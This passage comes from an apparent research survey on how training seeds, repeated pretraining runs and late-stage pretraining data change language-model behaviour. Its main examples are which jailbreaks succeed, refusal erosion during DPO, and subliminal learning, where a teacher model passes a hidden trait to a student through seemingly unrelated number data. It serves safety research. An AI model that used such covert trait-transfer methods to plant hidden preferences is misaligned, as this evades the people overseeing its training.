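Most of this early work measured stability by the standard deviation of a score, which doesn't show whether runs disagree on individual items. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with 20 seeds and compared standard deviation with six finer-grained measures. The measures tended to diverge more when the models were more stable, so a small spread in accuracy is a reason to check individual answers too.

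Zhou and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task, which gave ten pairs of models to compare. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05%, with a standard deviation across seeds of just 0.24 points. But two models trained with different seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Because there are two possible answers, one model must be right whenever they disagree, so each was right where the other was wrong on about 2.6% of the questions. Each model was wrong on about 15% of the questions overall, so changing the seed corrected roughly one in six of its mistakes and introduced about as many new ones.

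On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the standard deviation was even smaller, at 0.16 points. Yet by the same calculation, one model got right 29% of the items the other got wrong. Average accuracy was much less stable on COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two alternatives. Its standard deviation was 12.8 points, and two models trained with different seeds gave different answers on about a third of the items.

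These percentages probably won't carry over to chat models, which do much more than choose between two labels. But if retraining has a similar effect on refusals, a safety team that retrains its model and measures the same refusal rate can't assume its old list of successful jailbreaks is still accurate.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues studied how much a model's safety varies across seeds after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. They used two open models and two datasets, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that the model fulfils.

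Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The variation was largest for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four epochs on the Dolly dataset, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Training noise probably doesn't account for the whole range from 0.73 to 0.82. The figures seem to come from tests at temperature 0.7, so they include evaluation noise as well. That noise would be greatest if every request had the same chance, say 78%, of getting a harmful answer. The standard deviation from sampling alone would then be √(0.78 × 0.22 / 440), or about 0.02, and five tests of a single model would span about 0.046 on average. Real evaluation noise should be lower, because a model fulfils some requests almost always and others almost never. The range is also the widest among 20 combinations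 of model, dataset and epoch, so it overstates how much two typical runs would differ.

This noise obscures smaller effects more easily. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama-based models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had fine-tuned only one model might have concluded the opposite.

### Training noise against evaluation noise

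Evaluation noise is easy to underestimate when a test is short. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on mathematics benchmarks are highly sensitive to the random seed, sampling settings, prompt format and hardware. It also found that many reported gains depend on unclear comparisons or unreported sources of variation.

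*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used supervised fine-tuning on 59,107 examples to teach a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. It trained the model three times, changing only the seed, and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 questions at temperature zero to isolate training noise.

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
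| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers not in the requested format | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average score differed by up to 7.7 points across repeated runs, more than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured. They had been building new training datasets to fix smaller differences, and the repeats invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

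Two of the runs scored almost the same and the third collapsed, which looks more like BERT's failed runs than ordinary variation between runs. The collapse may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown statements didn't change.

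The paper describes training noise as roughly twice the sampling error, which it gives as ±3.4 points. This sampling error is the uncertainty from having used these 1,000 questions and not another 1,000. It is separate from the noise from testing a finished model again, which should be close to zero at temperature zero. The paper seems to compare the full 7.7-point range of the three runs with a margin that extends 3.4 points in each direction. Comparing standard deviations is fairer. The standard deviation is 4.4 points for training and, if ±3.4 is a 95% margin, about 1.7 points for the choice of questions, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the paper's 95% interval for the 4.4 figure is 2.3 to 27.7. The ratio could therefore be as low as 1.3 or much higher than 2.5.

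### Repeated reinforcement learning runs

Few teams repeat RL runs, probably because each run takes so much compute. For example, a single run of a 32-billion-parameter model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that trains models to carry out tasks on a computer. The team ran RL three times from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, on the same set of coding problems. The runs were nearly identical, but the team exported the models after different numbers of steps and used a different learning rate for one of them. The three models' average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the project's core benchmarks, and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks that the team had held back during development.

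Two of the runs had similar averages on the three development benchmarks, 21.7% and 21.2%, but their scores on individual benchmarks differed more. The first run scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks (13.5% vs. 8.6%), and lower on a different set of similar tasks (16.0% vs. 19.3%), so the differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from training. When the team tested one finished model twice, most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the score on a 50-task benchmark changed by about 11. The gap on Terminal-Bench is about two and a half times its standard error, but it is the largest of nine comparisons (three pairs of runs on each of three benchmarks), so it could be partly due to chance.

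Raoof and colleagues use the 2-point spread as a baseline for comparing eight RL datasets. The best dataset gave an average of 21.7% and the second-best 17.4%, a gap more than twice the spread. The other seven datasets gave averages between 14.1% and 17.4%, with four of them within half a point of each other, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

Zheng and colleagues ran cleaner repeats in their coding experiments. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs, rewarding a program only if it passed a set of tests. They varied how large the test inputs could be, and ran three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. After 6,000 steps, the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was at most 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.

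They also recorded how the programs failed. These are the results for the larger model on hard problems, with the standard deviation across seeds after each figure.

| Tests used for the reward | Ran out of time or memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs only | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
| All inputs | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

A stricter reward produced faster programs but also more incorrect ones, and both differences are several times larger than the spread across seeds. Seed repeats should be used this way, as a baseline for telling whether a change has an effect beyond noise.

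In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the noise was larger than the effect. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, and tested whether the model's written reasoning influenced its decisions. They counted how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how many changed when they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length. If the content of the reasoning matters, keeping half of it should change fewer decisions than filler does. The "dependence gap" is the share of decisions that filler changes minus the share that cutting changes. Before RL, it was 0.403 − 0.277 = +0.126.

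After RL that rewarded only correct decisions, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the three seeds. Each was statistically significant on its own (largest p = 0.020). Someone with only the first or third run would have concluded that the reasoning still mattered, while someone with only the second would have concluded that filler preserved decisions better than half of the real reasoning did. The significance test treats the conversations as the sample, so it can show that a particular trained model has a gap but not that the training method produces one. For that question, each run is a single observation.

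Mendi and Bent also tried a reward with a bonus for relying on the reasoning. Its runs gave gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Their average is 0.056 higher than under the accuracy reward, but that difference is only about one standard error when each run is treated as one observation. With one run per reward, the bonus could have appeared to raise the gap by up to 0.180 or lower it by up to 0.047.

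### Does rewarded accuracy repeat better than other behaviour?

The coding and conversation experiments suggest that repeated training runs reproduce the reward score more reliably than behaviour that doesn't affect it. This is unsurprising because the reward leads later updates to correct a drift that lowers it, but not one that leaves it unchanged. In the coding experiments, a program that is too slow for the tests and a program that gives wrong answers both earn zero, so the reward doesn't directly determine which kind of failure a model ends up with.

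When the reward used all inputs, the larger model's success rate varied by only 0.2 points across seeds, while its rate of wrong answers varied by 3.3. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the two rates can't describe the same problems. Failure rates of 8.7% and 49.0% leave at most 42.3% for success, and the reported success rate was 61.6%. The success rate probably comes from a larger and easier set of problems, which would make it vary less even if the explanation were wrong.

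*Why2Speak* doesn't settle the question because it doesn't report the accuracy of each seed. The dependence gap varied less when the reward included a bonus for relying on the reasoning, with a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.091 under the accuracy reward. But with three runs per reward, a ratio at least this extreme would occur about one time in eight if the two rewards were equally repeatable.

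The Greek experiment shows almost the reverse, since accuracy varied widely and the language of the reasoning didn't vary at all. This could still fit the general idea if what repeats well is whatever the training directly targets. In RL that is often accuracy, while SFT here trains the model to imitate Greek reasoning and doesn't reward correct answers on a benchmark. However, the Greek share was at its maximum of 1.00, so it had little room to vary. The length of the reasoning, which had no such ceiling, was 132, 148 and 152 words.

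The other experiments offer little support. In OpenThoughts-Agent, the spread on the held-back benchmarks was hardly larger than on the core ones. BERT fine-tuning is a clear counterexample, because the failed runs did badly on the task they were trained on.

The pattern is therefore at most a plausible hypothesis for runs in which optimization works properly. A good test would measure rewarded and unrewarded behaviour on the same prompts, in the same runs, with many more than three seeds. The answer matters for safety because training did not target many of the effects that worry researchers. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, a benchmark score that barely changes between seeds is weak evidence that such side effects are equally stable.

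### Why more seeds don't replace more starting models

Extra seeds make the result for one starting model more precise, but they don't show how far that model is from a typical one. In the invented example from the discussion of loss basins, results had a standard deviation of 5 points across starting models and 1 point across seeds. If a team uses n seeds of a single starting model to estimate a recipe's average result over many starting models, the typical error of its estimate is

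√(5² + 1²/n)

This is 5.10 points with one seed and still 5.00 with 25.

The team also can't assume that the training noise it measured applies to other starting models. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability when they fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT, but fine-tuning the larger version often failed. In the coding experiments, the 7-billion-parameter models varied more than the 32-billion-parameter ones. A comparison between two starting models therefore needs repeated runs from both. Even then, it shows only how those two models differ, not whether another pretraining run on the same data would have produced a model that behaves like either one.

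## Repeating pretraining on the same data

To find out whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a similar model, researchers need several complete runs, each followed by the same post-training. This takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model once and about 30 to post-train it. In October 2026 they published what seems to be the first such comparison of models trained to refuse harmful requests. Two models pretrained on the same data and given the same safety training failed on noticeably different jailbreaks, and the difference was almost as large as between models pretrained on different data.

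### Three pretraining runs for each dataset

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of models that AI2 pretrained on 25 "data recipes". Each recipe is a body of text and the choices of how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix its sources. For every recipe, DataDecide includes three 1-billion-parameter runs of 100 billion tokens each, which differ only in their pretraining seed.

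The researchers ran the same SFT and DPO twice on each of these 75 base models, changing only the order of the training examples between runs, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge labelled every answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt, and the researchers compared models by how closely their lists matched.

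Chang and colleagues use the noise-corrected correlation described earlier. With their main recipe, two models from one pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Each model's list had a reliability of about 0.945, the correlation expected if the same model answered all the prompts again. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 gives a noise-corrected correlation of 0.984.

An extra experiment suggests that the correction works. The team post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models, with the examples in the same order, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The corrected correlation between the original and repeated models was 0.9999, close to the 1 expected for models that behave identically.

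### Which jailbreaks work depends on the pretraining run

These are the averages for all 25 recipes.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the order of the post-training examples lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.984. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowers it by another 0.173, and changing the pretraining data lowers it by only 0.032 more. The three kinds of pair rank the same way by correlation in all 25 recipes.

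The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one list that a linear prediction from the other explains. One model's responses to the prompts therefore explain about 97% of the variation in the responses of another model from the same pretraining run, but only about 66% if the second model comes from a new run on the same data.

Even the correlation of 0.811 overstates how similar two runs are, because some requests are easy for every model to refuse and some jailbreaks work on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues were able to estimate and subtract the average effects of each request and each jailbreak format for a subset of the prompts. The correlation between runs on the same data then fell to about 0.42, while models from the same run still correlated above 0.9.

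But the differences are mostly of degree. A prompt that got past one model at least 90% of the time did the same to a model from another pretraining run on the same data in 60.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for another model from the same run. Only 0.2% of prompts, or about 7 of the 3,212, reversed completely between runs, working at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other. A red team that takes the tenth of prompts that work best on one model and tries them on a model from a new run succeeds about 7% less often on average. Most of those prompts are still useful, but their ranking is much less useful. The most effective of 91 published jailbreak formats was still the most effective on a new run in only 27% of model pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed changed.

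A model's pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched the second model from each run to the reference with the most similar list of failures. All 75 matches were correct, and with 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were still correct. When the references didn't include a model's own run, matching identified the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models, compared with 2 expected by chance. The models were post-trained with different seeds but the same recipe, so the test doesn't show that the pattern would persist after a different kind of fine-tuning.

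### Average refusal rates behave differently

The data affect how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. Across Chang and colleagues' 150 models, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rate, the choice of base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

These results are compatible because a shift that affects all prompts equally doesn't change a correlation. If one model complies 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their averages differ by 10 points but their correlation is 1. The post-training seed seems to have this kind of effect. It accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the averages but hardly changes which prompts are most effective.

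These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and the one for the base model's share from 16% to 59%. With a second automatic judge, the order reversed, with 49% for the base model and 23% for the data recipe. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the base model accounted for 72% and the data recipe for 12%. Chang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the data recipe matters more than the pretraining run for jailbreaks, even on average.

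Results vary enough between pretraining runs to make a comparison misleading if it uses only one model per dataset. When one model from each of two recipes was compared, the result contradicted the non-refusal ranking based on all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time. Splitting the variance by training stage can also help a team decide which stages to repeat.

### A repeated seed gives a different run

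Chang and colleagues' two same-seed reruns, mentioned earlier, show that little of the similarity between models from the same pretraining run comes from its seed. Models from the original run and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 with each other. On the same data, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from the same run at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore closed about 18% of the gap between the different-seed and same-run correlations.

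Even this small gain may not be general. On harmless prompts, the same-seed models correlated slightly less (0.819) than models from different seeds (0.851). Two further runs shared either the initial weights or the data order with the original, but not both, and neither had a detectable advantage over runs that shared only the data. All these comparisons used few base models, and the published intervals account for uncertainty about the prompts but not about the runs.

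In a short test with three copies of the run, the weights differed by a few millionths of their overall size after just one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the weights of a full rerun and those of the original was 94% of the distance between runs from different seeds.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of amplification directly in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They copied a checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter model, added a perturbation of size 0.00001 to the copy's weights, and continued training both models on identical batches. After 200 steps, the two models disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time, although their loss on held-out text was nearly the same. The perturbation also changed 16.2% of the answers to benchmark questions.

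The effect depended strongly on timing. After 1,000 steps, disagreement was about 27% for a perturbation at a sensitive checkpoint and at most 1.5% for one at a stable checkpoint. Perturbing the optimizer's running statistics had a similar effect to perturbing the weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss barely moves because many of the changed predictions are near-ties, where a tiny change in probability can put a different token first.

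In OLMo 2 1B, the disagreement was only about 2.3%, but the experiment continued training an already pretrained model for 2,000 steps, so it doesn't show that larger models are less sensitive when trained from scratch. Given Kwok and colleagues' results, we would expect more stability at that stage. Chang and colleagues' twelve repeated post-training runs fit this pattern. GPU differences during post-training had no measurable effect on behaviour, although the same kind of differences throughout pretraining had produced a new model.

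### The differences exist before post-training

None of this shows whether the differences between runs exist in the base models or appear only once safety training begins. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that base models already differ on individual questions. The study added 45 pretraining runs to the existing five for small Pythia models, an open family trained on a 300-billion-token collection of English text. This gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

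Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. Agreement on individual answers was lower. The researchers measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement (κ) with the original seed reached about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. The runs first became more alike, probably as they learned the same simple patterns, and then diverged. Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) have also tracked how runs with different seeds diverge during training.

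Small models often guess, so some of the disagreement may reflect weak preferences between answers. Still, it is plausible that Chang and colleagues' models inherited many of their differences from pretraining, and that the safety data then affected each base model differently.

Two of the ten pretraining runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden loss spikes and unusual accuracy. A single pretraining run may therefore be abnormal, just as a single BERT fine-tuning run may have failed. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the outliers only because they had other runs to compare them with.

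The suite also includes variants that are supposed to differ only in their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the released versions all had the same initial weights and had to pretrain new ones. Comparisons among the released variants therefore don't measure the effect of initialization.

### An accidental test with the wrong starting model

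Before their main experiment, Chang and colleagues checked their post-training by trying to reproduce AI2's released DPO version of OLMo 2 1B, starting from the weights named in the model card. Their average refusal rates were within 3 percentage points of AI2's on all seven prompt sources, which would normally count as a successful reproduction.

The match was worse on individual prompts. The new model's uncorrected correlation with AI2's was 0.811, while two of the team's own models with different post-training seeds correlated at 0.933. The correlation with AI2's model was lower because AI2 had started from a different branch of the same repository. After SFT, the weights of the team's model were more than 100 times as far from those of AI2's model as from those of the team's second seed.

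When the team started from the right branch, the correlation with AI2's model rose to 0.949, higher than the 0.922 between the team's own runs with different seeds. But the average refusal rates now matched on only six of the seven sources, so someone who checked only the averages would have preferred the wrong starting model. On the seventh source, the rates differed by 5.2 points, about as much as they did between the team's own runs.

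### How far to trust the jailbreak results

The largest weakness in the main study is its automatic judge, which often misclassified refusals as compliance. In an audit of 383 responses from the 150 models, the non-refusal rate was 54.9% by the judge's labels and 29.7% by human annotators' labels. The judge flagged nearly all the real non-refusals, but the annotators labeled only 52.8% of the flagged responses as non-refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate over all 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

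The judge could inflate the correlation between two models from the same pretraining run if they write nearly identical responses and it makes the same mistake on both. Random mistakes are less of a concern because they would only add noise. To test for shared mistakes, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one or what the judge had decided. With three responses per prompt and no noise correction, the correlation based on their labels was 0.156 higher for models that shared a run than for models that shared only data. Based on the judge's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203.

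The human result has a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge could still have inflated it considerably. The annotators disagreed fairly often, and one of them had registered the study's predictions in advance. However, each annotator's labels alone gave a positive difference, and the effect also appeared with the second automatic judge.

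The other main limit is the range of models, which all come from the DataDecide family and have at most 1 billion parameters. Replacing the safety data with other public datasets left the gap between sharing a run and sharing only data almost unchanged (0.178 against 0.175), so the result doesn't depend on one set of refusal examples. However, a large developer could use much larger and more varied safety data, which might narrow the gap.

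Results from smaller models don't help to predict what happens in larger ones. The gap was smaller at 1 billion parameters (0.171) than at 150 million (0.204) or 300 million (0.211), but with the second judge it was smaller at 150 million than at 1 billion. The smallest models also complied with most of the jailbreaks, which left less room for them to differ. Researchers could run the experiment on larger models. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different initial weights, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

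### Why older BERT experiments seem to disagree

Earlier work on BERT seems to show the opposite. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Researchers can fine-tune each model several times and compare the variation from pretraining with the variation from fine-tuning. According to Chang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found in 2021 that in BERT suites like this, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. In the jailbreak study, the new pretraining run lowered the correlation about 11 times as much as the new post-training seed did.

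One likely reason is that a new fine-tuning seed changes more in the BERT experiments. Fine-tuning BERT to classify text normally adds an output layer with random weights, and often uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It also tends to use small datasets, and Mosbach and colleagues showed that the standard recipe was unstable. Chang and colleagues added no new weights, turned dropout off, and trained on more than 800,000 SFT examples, so their post-training seed was much less likely to cause disagreement.

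The behaviour being measured also differs. A BERT model is usually tested on the task it has just learned, with questions much like its training examples, so the data largely determine the right answer whatever the starting model. Safety data specify less about how to respond to jailbreaks, so the starting model should have more influence there. The BERT research gives some support to this explanation, because measures of social bias, which task training doesn't target, did shift with the pretraining seed.

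So the two results probably don't conflict, but nobody seems to have tested these explanations directly. One test would be to fine-tune the MultiBERTs with only the data order changed, then compare how much they disagree on ordinary questions and on unusual ones.

### Cognitive biases follow the base model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines a similar question for behaviour unrelated to refusals. It measures 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version with the misleading element.

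Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. The original developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained all four combinations with three seeds each, then checked whether the models' bias scores grouped more closely by base model or by instruction data.

| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
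|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models built on different base models were about 12% further apart than models that shared one. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. The base model therefore mattered more, but neither grouping separated the models clearly. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for the base model and 0.028 for the instruction data.

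Most of this training used LoRA, which limits how much fine-tuning can change a model and so might exaggerate the base model's influence. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had trained, so LoRA is less likely to explain the result.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so any of these could explain their different biases. The experiment supports the claim that swapping the base model changes these biases more than swapping the instruction data does. It can't show whether pretraining OLMo a second time on the same data would produce different biases. Chang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for refusals.

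### Subliminal learning

The starting model can also affect what a model learns from data that another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it write number sequences, filtered them, and fine-tuned a student on what was left. The student came to prefer the same animal. This worked when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting models were initialized independently.

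A short calculation shows why a shared start helps. Suppose both begin from weights θ₀, and the teacher's fine-tuning has moved it by a small amount d. For any input x, let g be the gradient of the model's output at θ₀. By the first-order expansion used earlier, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · d. If the student trains to match the teacher on x with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, its weights move by

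η (g · d) g

The part of this movement along d is proportional to (g · d)², which is never negative. Whatever x is about, training on it therefore moves the student in the direction the teacher moved, or at least not in the opposite direction. If the student starts from different weights, its gradient is different and the corresponding product can be positive or negative, so this guarantee no longer holds.

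Under these assumptions, a shared start is therefore enough for some movement towards the teacher, but the calculation doesn't prove that it is necessary. Cloud and colleagues' failed transfers suggested that it might be. Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and found transfer between models that didn't share a start.

The experiments varied what the teacher and student had in common and measured how far the student's probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of a matched control trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows the results for number sequences. The second column gives the number of students that exceeded every control, and the third gives the median increase among those students.

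| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: random initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: neither initial weights nor pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |

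In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require a shared start. A shared start still makes a large difference, though. "Initialization" here can mean either the random weights before pretraining or the trained model from which fine-tuning begins. Sharing the random weights helped in Pythia but not clearly in OLMo. Sharing the finished pretrained model gave by far the strongest transfer in both.

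Some of the signal may be simple enough for any model to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often each number appeared. Training on these kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of one model in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so more of the signal in OLMo must lie in how the numbers follow one another.

They also tried training in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Traits then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. But this is weaker evidence for transfer through unrelated data, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name, even when the name never appears in the text. When they removed animal names from the calculation in one version of this training, transfer fell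 sharply. Almost no transfer remained from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears in a Qwen model if the system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) changes between fine-tuning and testing. The title's claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA seems too strong, since Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights without LoRA.

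The main risk for a team trying to reproduce someone else's post-training comes from data that a language model wrote. If the original team's starting model also generated the data, the trained model may have traits that the same data would pass on only weakly to a different starting model. The evidence so far mostly concerns harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Tang and colleagues used small base models, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

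## Changing what a model reads last before post-training

Repeating a pretraining run changes the starting model in ways that nobody chose, but researchers can also change it on purpose. They take one checkpoint, train copies of it on different text, and then post-train every copy in the same way. This takes far less compute than pretraining from scratch, and it can help identify which features of a starting model affect the result. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, July 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The models refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate after SFT, but their refusal rates fell by quite different amounts in the next stage of training.

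### Six endings for one pretraining run

Lu and colleagues took OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies, or branches. They trained each branch on a "final window" of 500 million more tokens, all from one kind of text:

- web pages filtered for educational value (the baseline)
- web pages chosen with a different filter
- writing about how AI should behave, such as model specifications and surveys of people's values
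- safety text, which presents harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and then criticizes or revises the drafts
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 response pairs from a general preference dataset. The researchers ran these two stages with three seeds per branch.

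A branch might refuse more than another after DPO only because it already refused more before. Lu and colleagues therefore measure refusal erosion, which is the fall in the refusal rate during a training stage. For branch c,

E(c) = R_SFT(c) − R_post(c)

where R_SFT(c) is the share of harmful requests that the branch refuses after SFT, and R_post(c) is the share it refuses after the later stage. A branch's protection is how much less refusal it loses than the web baseline:

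P(c) = E(web) − E(c)

The table gives the results for DPO in percentage points, leaving out test prompts that also appear in the safety text.

| Test set | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the requests on average and the safety branch 88.2%. The two were within about a point of each other on instruction following and general capability. Subtracting the erosion during DPO gives final refusal rates of about 57% for the web branch and 64% for the safety branch. A developer comparing the two after SFT would have had a slight reason to choose the web branch, even though it was the worse starting model for DPO.

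The protection had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across seeds, so noise in SFT and DPO is unlikely to explain it. Each branch went through the final window once, so the seeds don't measure variation from that stage. But a separate safety branch that trained on its documents once, instead of about 2.3 times, lost similar amounts of refusal, so an unusual run is also unlikely to explain the protection.

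The refusal test is crude because it just looks for ten phrases, such as "I cannot", near the start of a response. Lu and colleagues checked it against a trained classifier, and the two agreed on 97% to 99% of responses. Across five test sets, the average protection was 8.2 points when measured with the classifier and 9.3 points when measured with the phrases.

Protection depended on the kind of text. Mathematics and the differently filtered web pages gave none. Writing about how AI should behave also gave none on average, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety branch can't simply have memorized how to refuse. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, mostly on XSTest, and after DPO its branch's overall refusal rate didn't differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Nobody has explained why textbook-style prose would help.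 In another control, the researchers skipped the final window, and the model lost 37.8 points, so even additional web text seems to make refusals slightly more durable.

The six branches were not perfectly matched after SFT. The paper's test for any difference among them gives F = 3.3, or a p-value of about 0.04 for 18 models. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the safety branch started slightly below the web branch.

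### Arithmetic training also erodes refusals

Lu and colleagues then replaced DPO with GRPO, rewarding the web and safety branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. On a second task, combining given numbers to reach a target, the refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points.

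The refusals changed even though this training contained no harmful requests, because the same weights produce both arithmetic answers and refusals. Under the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the refusals would have stayed the same, because the formula treats each prompt separately. The size of the change would depend on the starting model's gradients, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

The mechanism is still unknown. In a check with one seed, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17%, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less. A probe for an internal "refusal direction" didn't clearly separate the branches.

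### Order, a second model family and over-refusal

To test whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues trained two new branches on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and the same 500 million tokens of web text, in opposite orders. DPO erosion averaged 20.9 points over the three test sets when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first, about as much as in branches trained only on web text. The later web text removed the protection, so a list of a model's pretraining sources, without their order, would not be enough to predict its erosion.

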